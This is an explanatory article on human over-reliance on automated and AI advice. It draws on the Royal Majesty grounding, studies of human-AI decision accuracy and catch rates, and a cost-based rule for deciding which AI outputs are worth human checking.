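# Over-reliance on AI advice and the failure to notice cases that need human judgement

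## What over-reliance on advice is and how it does harm

Over-reliance on AI advice means accepting advice that is wrong, or leaving to an AI system a case that needed a person. It can happen wherever a person, here called a *reviewer*, receives a system's advice or watches it work and has the power to overrule it. A reviewer might be a radiologist who reads scans with the help of software, or a ship's officer who watches an autopilot. Organisations keep reviewers to deal with the cases the system gets wrong. But when a system is nearly always right, reviewers have little reason to look closely, and they tend to check it less the longer it performs well. Researchers studied this problem in aircraft and ships decades before language models existed, and one of the best documented cases happened at sea.

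### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on June 9, 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening, in clear weather and calm seas, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) and found that the only equipment failure was in a cable.

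About 52 minutes after departure, the cable between the ship's GPS receiver and its antenna disconnected. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from speed and compass heading, with no allowance for wind or current. To signal the change, it chirped for one second, showed the small letters SOL and DR on its screen, and attached an "invalid" flag to the data it sent to the autopilot. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' console, and the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimated position, and the radar display at the console kept showing the ship on its planned track while wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed it steadily off course.

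To detect bad position data, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. After the antenna signal was lost, however, both positions came from the same speed log and gyrocompass, so they matched and the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

The officers also made a manual check, plotting the ship's position on a paper chart every hour as the master required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots always matched the display and could not reveal a GPS error. Loran-C, a second positioning system that uses radio stations on land, showed the ship's true position at the time of the grounding. Two of the officers testified that they had compared the two systems from time to time, and the third said that he kept Loran-C in case GPS failed. The NTSB concluded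 that nobody had been making deliberate cross-checks.

On the last evening, the officers had several signs that the ship was off course, but they were, in the NTSB's phrase, "sailing the map display". The chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he assumed it was the entrance buoy. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer relieved him at 20:00. Soon after 20:30, the lookouts reported high red lights, which were radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer never found the next buoy along the route, but when the master asked about it, at about 21:45 and again at about 22:00, he said he had seen it. He later testified that he gave this answer because he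 had "checked the GPS and was on track". A few minutes after the master left the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged this report, as he had the one about the red lights, but acted on neither.

### Two errors, and the failure before them

One of the two kinds of error in this case is an *omission error*, a failure to act because the system raised no alert. The officers had come to treat the position alarm as the sign of bad GPS data, since it had usually gone off during earlier spells of poor reception, and they no longer checked the letters on the receiver itself. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion," in which people stop reading the main indicator and wait for the alarm meant to back it up. It took the term from the researchers Wiener and Curry, who had warned of the problem in 1980. The agency had seen the same thing in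 the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet near Detroit. That crew apparently trusted a warning system to tell them if the wing flaps and slats were wrongly set for take-off, and did not check them by hand.

A *commission error* is acting on a system's wrong recommendation. The map display amounted to advice about where the ship was, and both officers followed it, the chief officer when he named the buoy and the second officer when he discounted what the lookouts saw. The officers had a specific wrong position to check and evidence against it. In an omission error, nothing prompts the reviewer to check, so a remedy for one error may not help with the other. For example, an instruction to question every recommendation does not help when the system has made none.

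Both errors followed from an earlier failure to notice that the situation needed human judgement. The second officer could have read the Loran-C set, or doubled the radar's range from 6 to 12 miles, which would have brought Nantucket onto the screen. He could also have pressed a button to show the water depth on his console. He knew how to do these things but saw no reason to. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a chapter on why people misuse automation, describes something similar called "recognition errors", in which operators do not realise that they have a manual alternative as well as an automated one. The chapter distinguishes these from errors in judging how useful each alternative would be. The distinction matters in practice because even a reviewer with excellent judgement adds nothing to a case if they don't notice that it needs judgement.

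How far to blame the officers is open to argument. The NTSB listed their overreliance first in its statement of probable cause, but it also named the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge equipment and the procedures for using it. *On Your Watch*, a later analysis of the voyage, starts from the principle that people do reasonable things given their knowledge, goals and limited resources. On that view, it is more useful to ask why the officers' actions made sense to them at the time than to list what they should have done, which explains nothing. Much of the NTSB's evidence supports this. The officers had seen the letters SOL and DR many times during brief, harmless losses of signal. The receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer never connected one. The false report to the master about the buoy is the hardest to excuse, although the officer seems to have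 inferred the buoy's presence from the display.

### Over-reliance and its neighbours

Writers on over-reliance blur several distinct terms. *Under-reliance*, the opposite of over-reliance, is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) discuss the Royal Majesty accident alongside paper mills where some operators reduced the benefit of automated controllers by refusing to use them. Such losses seldom lead to an accident inquiry.

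*Automation bias* is using a system's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. *Complacency* is monitoring a system less closely than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. The crew of the Royal Majesty showed complacency when they failed to read the letters on the receiver, and automation bias when they trusted the map over the lookouts. Neither has to end in a mistake. A doctor who copies a correct diagnosis from the software without thinking about it shows automation bias but still treats the patient correctly. The same habit becomes over-reliance when the system gets a case wrong.

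By definition, rarely checking a system is complacent only if the system warrants more checking. A system that hardly ever fails, at a task where failure does little harm, may warrant very little. People who accuse someone of complacency tend to forget that they first need to know how reliable the system really was.

Studies often measure something narrower than any of these definitions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review. It counts the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then accepted the system's wrong answer. This usefully leaves out cases the person would have got wrong anyway, but it captures only commission errors, and only in people who had already formed their own view. It would not have counted the error of the Royal Majesty's second officer, because he had not first made a correct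 judgement.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into four categories, and most later work starts from this division. *Use* is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk all influence that choice, but it is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ widely. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which appears as failures of monitoring and biased decisions. It is affected by workload, the system's reliability and how noticeably the system displays its state.

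*Disuse* is the neglect of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose one reading in a thousand is faulty, and a detector flags 99% of faulty readings and 1% of sound ones. In 100,000 readings, it will flag 99 of the 100 faulty readings and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. About ten in every eleven alarms will be false, and operators who start to ignore them are responding to how often the alarms have been wrong.

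The fourth category is *abuse*, which designers and managers commit when they automate a function without due regard for the people who remain, whose jobs become whatever the machine leaves over. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the second officer learned the bridge system in three weeks on the job, with no formal course or examination, although the manufacturer sold training. The manufacturer also warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest, and proposed automating the overseeing as well.

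*A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), notes that misuse and disuse of automation are both common. Making reviewers more suspicious of all advice is therefore a poor cure, since it may only replace over-reliance with under-reliance. The usual recommendation is to match trust to the aid's actual reliability. This is sound for setting the average level of trust, but it doesn't identify the particular cases in which the aid is wrong. An officer who knew exactly how often GPS receivers fail would still not have known that this one had failed on this voyage.

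### Why the harm can stay hidden

Good advice raises average results, but the average can hide what happens when the advice is bad. Suppose that a doctor working alone reads 850 of 1,000 scans correctly. An AI reads 950 correctly, and the doctor, who now sees its answers first, accepts them all. The doctor now gets 100 more scans right but catches none of the AI's 50 errors. If the doctor would have read 30 of those 50 scans correctly alone, the overall gain of 100 is the difference between 130 scans that are now read correctly and 30 that are now read incorrectly.

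The clinic may still be right to use the AI. That depends partly on what the 30 lost scans were, since a few missed cancers can outweigh many corrected minor errors. Either way, the clinic would be wrong to count the doctor as a safeguard, because on these figures the doctor's review changes no outcome. To see this, the clinic needs to measure the catch rate, for cases in which the AI was wrong, separately from the keep rate, for cases in which it was right.

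Experience does not correct the mistake either, because as long as a GPS receiver works, a voyage ends the same way whether or not anyone cross-checks it. The NTSB thought that three and a half years of good service might have persuaded the Royal Majesty's officers that they no longer needed two independent sources of position. Records of review can mislead in the same way. Anyone who had inspected the ship's chart that evening would have found a position plotted every hour, as the master had ordered, all agreeing with the display.

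### From cockpits to language models

Concern about over-reliance began in aviation. By the time it reported on the Royal Majesty, the NTSB could cite airline accidents going back to 1972 in which pilots had failed to monitor their instruments during automated flight. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation", and in the early 1990s psychologists reproduced the lapses in the laboratory.

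Medical researchers began studying over-reliance as hospitals adopted software that suggests diagnoses and treatments. Earlier research had mostly linked automation bias to people handling several tasks at once, such as pilots. But *Stuck on Suggestions* cites work from 2017 that found it in people with a single task, where the effort of verifying the output may itself be a cause. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) contrasts automation bias with the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should remain with humans, and with the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for diagnostic AI. A clinician who habitually defers to the system may formally comply with such rules without exercising the judgement they are meant to protect.

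With language models, the concern has spread to general office work, programming and everyday questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and finds that it persists with the new tools. The survey also suggests that people may lose skills they stop practising. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it cites a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. One study of one procedure cannot establish a general decline, but if the effect is common, over-reliance reinforces itself, because reviewers who have lost the skill are less able to catch the system's errors even when they look.

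The reviewer may now also be a machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies language models that search software for security flaws with the help of older code-analysis programs. It examines whether the models rely too much on a program's report that code is safe, and tests remedies first devised for people, such as having the model commit to its own judgement before it sees the program's result.

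## Measuring whether a person improves on the AI

To find out whether a reviewer adds anything, an organisation has to score the AI alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases, against known correct answers. Many evaluations leave out the AI's own score and show only that doctors or clerks do better with the software than without it. That result may justify buying the software, but keeping the doctor or clerk in the decision is justified only if the pair does better than the AI alone.

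The next step is to split the joint results by whether the AI was right. Let p be the AI's accuracy, k the keep rate and c the catch rate. The AI is right in a fraction p of the cases, and the final answer is still right in k of those. In the remaining 1 − p the AI is wrong, and the reviewer puts a fraction c of them right. The accuracy of the pair is therefore

pk + (1 − p)c.

Since the AI alone scores p, review raises accuracy only if

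(1 − p)c > p(1 − k).

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 21% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer changes 45 of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 21 of the wrong ones, which leaves 876 right answers. The pair is right 87.6% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. To break even while still keeping 95% of the right answers, the reviewer would have to correct 45% of the AI's errors.

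Now suppose a better system is right 99% of the time. It makes only ten errors in 1,000 cases, while a reviewer with the same keep rate spoils about 50 of its 990 right answers. Even if the reviewer caught all ten errors, accuracy would fall to about 95%. With a catch rate of 0.21, the reviewer could spoil only two right answers without lowering accuracy. In general, to improve on a system with accuracy p, a reviewer must be more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. That ratio is 9 for a system that is 90% accurate and 99 for one that is 99% accurate, so the same reviewer can improve on the first system's results and make the second's worse.

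Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but some may matter more to an organisation than others. In the 90% example, review is still worthwhile if the benefit of correcting an average error is more than about 2.1 times the harm of spoiling an average right answer. A hospital could reasonably decide that catching a missed cancer meets this threshold, though it should set the weights before it sees the results.

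On yes-or-no questions, review raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right, because overruling a wrong answer always corrects it and overruling a right answer always makes it wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this for a person and an AI who first judge a case separately. If the final answer always follows their shared view when they agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if, when they disagree, the final answer is right more than half the time both in cases where it follows the person and in cases where it follows the AI. With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so the organisation has to count directly how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers were made wrong.

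The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate precisely, because good systems make few errors for a reviewer to catch. If a reviewer catches five errors out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Scoring many more cases narrows the interval, as does adding seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among the real ones.

### What the pooled experiments show

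Across published experiments, people usually do better with AI than without it, but the pair usually does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found this in 2024 by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them on systems older than generative AI. In their data, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts, working together helped more where people were already better than the AI. Where the AI was better, human involvement often lowered performance. This is expected from the break-even condition, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for people to correct and more right answers for them to change by mistake.

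In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in 2024. They did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 2024. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten experiment results included a score for the AI alone.

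These averages are a poor guide to any one workplace because more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments, which covered many tasks and ways of working. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding is exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked 30 at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

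### Help that lowers the catch rate

A pooled shortfall doesn't show whether reviewers caught too few errors or overturned too many right answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using tasks that resemble overseeing AI systems. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 paid online raters. The raters decided, for instance, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The team chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

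Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items only the people were right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was, so anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. A less accurate judge can be the better check on a model if it makes different mistakes. People were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

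Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was highly confident in, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy changed little, to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on the items Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help. On Gemini's errors, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. On the items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's, which offset the losses in the overall figures.

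For Sonnet, the two changes offset each other. Its figures imply a keep rate of about 76% without help and 83.5% with it. At the higher keep rate, the raters needed to catch 31% of Sonnet's errors to match Sonnet, but they caught only 20.6%. These catch and keep rates are approximate because the team scored raters against the answer each model gave alone, which could differ from the advice the rater saw. On factual questions, for example, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

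The raters' choices suggest why the help failed. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly looked over its answers. Some of the losses were on items where a mistake would matter most. For detailed robot plans that were unsafe, the raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

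All of these comparisons between conditions are observational. The team ran each condition as a separate online study, with different people in each condition of a dataset, and cannot show that people were assigned at random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people answering the robot tasks unassisted. Part of the fall in the catch rate may therefore come from differences between the raters. The fall was large and appeared with both kinds of help, so these differences are unlikely to explain all of it, but only a randomised trial could show how much the help caused.

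The team also found two faults in its data that could mislead anyone running such a comparison. At first, the unassisted condition had about seven answers per factual question and the assisted conditions about three. A vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, so this made the assistance look less helpful than it was. On the culture questions, the scoring software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers from the subtask condition. Most of the apparent benefit of the subtasks on those questions came from this fault.

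### Choosing between two answers

If showing people the AI's answer weakens their judgement, an organisation could collect the two answers separately and choose between them. Using a rule to choose case by case is called *routing*. Routing beats the AI alone only if it picks the person's answer on more items where only the person is right than items where only the AI is right. The possible gain from routing between Sonnet and unassisted people was 12.7 points.

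Shi and colleagues captured almost none of the possible gain from choosing between the person's answer and the model's. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, way of adjusting that measure, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Some rules did help a little. One compared how consistently Sonnet answered over five attempts with how much the three unassisted raters agreed, then took the answer of the more consistent side. On the test items, this raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%.

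Routing fails when confidence is a poor sign of correctness. One test is how often a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for agreement among the human raters, compared with 50% for a useless signal. Confident errors are especially harmful. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases where the raters were right, and the routing rule kept Sonnet's answer each time.

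The team also had a language model read each question and decide whether a person or the AI should answer it, using written rules about where people had done better in an earlier study. This method scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier patterns apparently did not carry over to the new tasks, so an organisation probably can't borrow its routing rules from elsewhere. Abstention, in which the AI withholds its answer, also depends on a usable sign that the AI is likely to be wrong.

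### Where the gains outweighed over-reliance

A randomised trial of legal review had a better outcome. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can grant the plaintiff's claim by issuing a default judgment. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes per debt case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. They then built an assistant that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and links its explanation to passages in the case file.

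The trial randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes for each case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. Averaged over the trial's seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the assistant helped the students, but only weak evidence that the students improved on the assistant.

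The assisted students did over-rely on the assistant in some cases, accepting a wrong recommendation where students without it had got the answer right. But they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost to its wrong ones. The linked passages may explain much of the difference between these students and the raters in the oversight tasks. Checking a quoted payment date takes much less time than finding it in a 55-page file, and the clearest gains came on requirements that needed such searches.

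It is less certain how well the students caught defective cases, because most cases were sound. Two requirements had no defects, and another had six. With the assistant, students caught 63% of the defects in debtors' addresses, compared with 68% without it, but that was a difference of one case. The students were also newcomers with more time than court staff have.

Physicians can also improve their answers by revising them after AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered four questions about the case, and could then revise their answers after receiving advice from the language model GPT-4. They were randomly assigned to see either a white man or a Black woman as the patient. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for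 the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Much of the gain came on a question about what to do first, where only 12% of physicians had initially chosen to send the patient to the emergency department.

The trial shows that physicians will take good advice, but it cannot show whether they added anything to GPT-4, because it used a single case and compared physicians with their own first answers. The advice has also changed. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two to three days. That was the wrong answer that 62% of the physicians had given at first, so the later advice would sometimes have confirmed their mistake.

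Trials that did score the model alone have not shown clinicians improving on it. In a diagnosis trial described by Goh and colleagues, the model alone did better than physicians, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their performance. In a second trial they describe, on managing patients' treatment, access did help, but the physicians still did not exceed the model. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, found average diagnostic accuracy of 75% with conventional resources. With a specially designed AI, accuracy was 82% when the clinician gave an opinion first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over clinicians using it was not statistically significant.

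### Measures that use the person's first answer

A reviewer may accept the AI's wrong answer out of deference or because they have no better one, so a low catch rate does not prove over-reliance. To separate these cases, researchers ask people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this method. Ten used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023.

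*Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, because those cases don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. If a reviewer has a low catch rate but high relative self-reliance, the problem is probably the reviewer's knowledge of the task, and warnings about trusting the AI will do little good.

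Campagner and colleagues published counts from seven clinical studies that recorded first answers. These counts yield the percentages below.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Keep rate | Catch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 80 | 66 | 16 | 91 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 83 | 29 | 41 | 86 |
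| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 | 84 | 49 | 37 | 85 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 90 | 39 | 34 | 85 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 90 | 63 | 34 | 78 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 95 | 42 | 77 | 64 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79 | 78 | 88 | 89 | 86 | 81 | 90 |

The person and the AI together did better than either alone in the last three studies, and worse than the AI alone in the first four. Catching many of the AI's errors was not enough to improve on it. The radiologists who read knee scans caught 66% of their AI's errors but did not improve on it, because they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions caught 42% of their AI's errors and did improve on it.

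Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. Their counts point more towards under-reliance, because clinicians often overruled the AI when it was right. Across the four studies, clinicians who were wrong at first rejected correct advice in 1,339 of 2,016 cases, or 66%. Clinicians who were right at first accepted wrong advice in 169 of 1,188 cases, or 14%.

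The design of the four studies may have made clinicians more reluctant to accept correct advice. They gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. Clinicians who see the advice first could behave quite differently. All four studies also used a simulated AI, whereas clinicians in the colorectal and X-ray studies, which used real systems, accepted correct advice far more readily. Where asking for a first answer would disrupt the work too much, a separate group can review the same cases without advice for comparison, as in the trial of default judgments.

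### The cost of rejecting good advice

More direct studies of how experts weigh advice also find under-reliance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) experimentally varied the information that professional radiologists received. Extra information about the patient improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not, on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence, although a radiologist and an AI examining the same image will often respond to the same features. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, likewise found that people neglect the advice.

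Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, the best arrangement is to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This avoids both over-reliance and under-reliance, but it requires a reliable rule for assigning cases. The routing results on oversight tasks suggest that such a rule can be hard to find. Finding one may be easier in radiology, where an AI can give a probability for each finding.

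Rejecting an AI's advice does more harm the further the AI's accuracy exceeds the person's. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case records from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. If both faced the same cases, the system was right in at least 84% of those where only one of them was. A physician who always kept their own diagnosis when the two disagreed would lose most of the benefit of using the system. A physician may still catch some of the system's errors, but separate accuracy scores cannot show how many.

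In ordinary practice, organisations often know only how frequently reviewers agree with the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

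The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists had stopped rejecting good advice, or that they had stopped checking the advice. Mortality can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because it depends on much besides how scans are read. To find out, the hospitals would need to establish the true diagnosis for the scans where the radiologist and the software disagreed, and for a sample of those where they agreed.

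## Deciding which cases are worth checking

Reviewers are a safeguard only if they check some of an AI's output, but checking all of it uses up much of the time the AI saves. How much they should check depends on the system and the task.

### When rare checks are enough

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that their colleagues had been calling people complacent without establishing how much checking was right. An operator usually has several things to watch, and looking at one takes attention from the others. If one almost never fails, the best strategy is to look at it rarely. An operator who does this will still miss some failures that happen between looks, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that the real one looked less often. Looking more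 often than the ideal is also a mistake, because it takes attention from other tasks.

In simulator experiments, people missed more failures when the automation had been consistently reliable. One criticism of these experiments is that counting missed failures shows how well people detected them, but not whether they checked the automation too rarely.

One possible ideal rate of checking comes from the sampling theorem in communications engineering. An observer needs at least 2W samples a second to follow a signal that varies at up to W cycles a second. A needle that takes a minute to swing up and back would need a look at least every 30 seconds. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey objected that the theorem doesn't account for the time and effort of looking or the value of what the observer sees. Under the theorem, two dials that move equally fast would get the same number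 of looks, even if one showed the cabin temperature and the other the altitude. By then, Bahner and colleagues had found a way to measure checking separately from missed failures, by comparing what people checked with what they needed to check.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) defined the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and measured how efficient each participant's actual strategy was. They then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored less efficiently than the others, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse.

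The model's optimal strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with Moray and Inagaki's point that a reliable system should be checked less often, and so how we judge these participants depends heavily on the choice of model. Someone who reviews AI advice one case at a time can use a simpler calculation.

### The cost-of-checking rule

A check is worth making when

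p × c × L > k,

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong on the case, c is the chance that a check would catch and correct the error, L is the loss if the error stands, and k is the cost of the check. The cost includes whatever else the reviewer would have done with the time.

The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty used positions from the GPS receiver itself, so c was zero for a GPS error. Suppose that comparing the receiver with Loran-C took a dollar's worth of an officer's time and would have exposed any fault. With about $7 million at stake, the comparison was worth making if the chance of a fault that would otherwise ground the ship was greater than one in seven million. On these assumptions the officers were complacent, even though the receiver had worked well for years.

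Most office work has smaller losses and dearer checks, so the choice of cases matters more. Suppose that an AI handles 1,000 cases. In 950 ordinary ones, it has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and in 50 unusual ones it has a 20% chance. A check costs £30 and catches half the errors, an uncaught error costs £10,000, and reviewers never overturn a right answer. The expected results are:

| Cases checked | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Cost of checks | Net gain |
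|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.5 | £54,750 | £30,000 | £24,750 |
| The 50 unusual cases | 5.0 | £50,000 | £1,500 | £48,500 |
| 50 cases at random | 0.3 | £2,740 | £1,500 | £1,240 |

Checking 50 cases known to be unusual gains nearly twice as much as checking every case, and about 39 times as much as checking 50 at random.

Each check costs £30. A check on an unusual case is worth £1,000, but a check on an ordinary case is worth only £5, so it loses £25. A manager who knew only the average error rate would miss this difference. Across all 1,000 cases the AI is wrong 1.1% of the time, which makes the average check worth about £55, so the manager would conclude that reviewers should check everything.

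A reviewer who sorts the cases imperfectly can still do better than one who checks them all. If the reviewer picks 50 cases, this holds as long as at least 27 of them are unusual. Missing an unusual case gives up a net gain of £970, which is much worse than checking an ordinary case needlessly. On these figures, a warning sign is worth acting on even if it appears in 38 ordinary cases for every unusual one.

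This result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers never overturn a right answer. Suppose they wrongly overturn just 1% of the right answers they check, and each of these mistakes also costs £10,000. Checking everything would then lose about £74,000, because reviewers would overturn about ten right answers and correct only five or six wrong ones. Checking the 50 unusual cases would still gain £44,500. Choosing cases well therefore saves reviewers' time and reduces the number of right answers they overturn.

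An organisation can estimate the error risk for any group of cases it can define in advance, such as handwritten forms or patients under two years old, by establishing the right answers for a sample. It should keep sampling ordinary cases too, even though those checks lose money, because otherwise it would not learn that their risk had risen. In the example, checking ordinary cases starts to pay when their error risk passes 0.6%. Small samples will not reveal such a rise. If checks catch half of the errors, 1,000 checks would find about three errors on average at a risk of 0.6%, and fewer than one at 0.1%.

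Some unusual cases will not fit any group the organisation has defined. For these, the organisation depends on reviewers to adjust their own checking.

### Adjusting to a system's overall reliability

People rely more on better systems, but they adjust imperfectly. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of people using imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms that signal a fault. They found that people did worse with an aid than without one when it was right less than about 70% of the time.

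According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even though they could ignore it and would do better without it. With highly reliable aids, people do better than they would unaided, but not as well as if they depended on the aid completely. People thus seem to adjust their reliance too little, trusting poor aids too much and good aids not enough.

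*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis that tested aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability, found that people came closest to making the best possible use of an aid when its reliability was low, although the two more reliable aids helped them more. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because people lose little by misusing an aid that is nearly useless.

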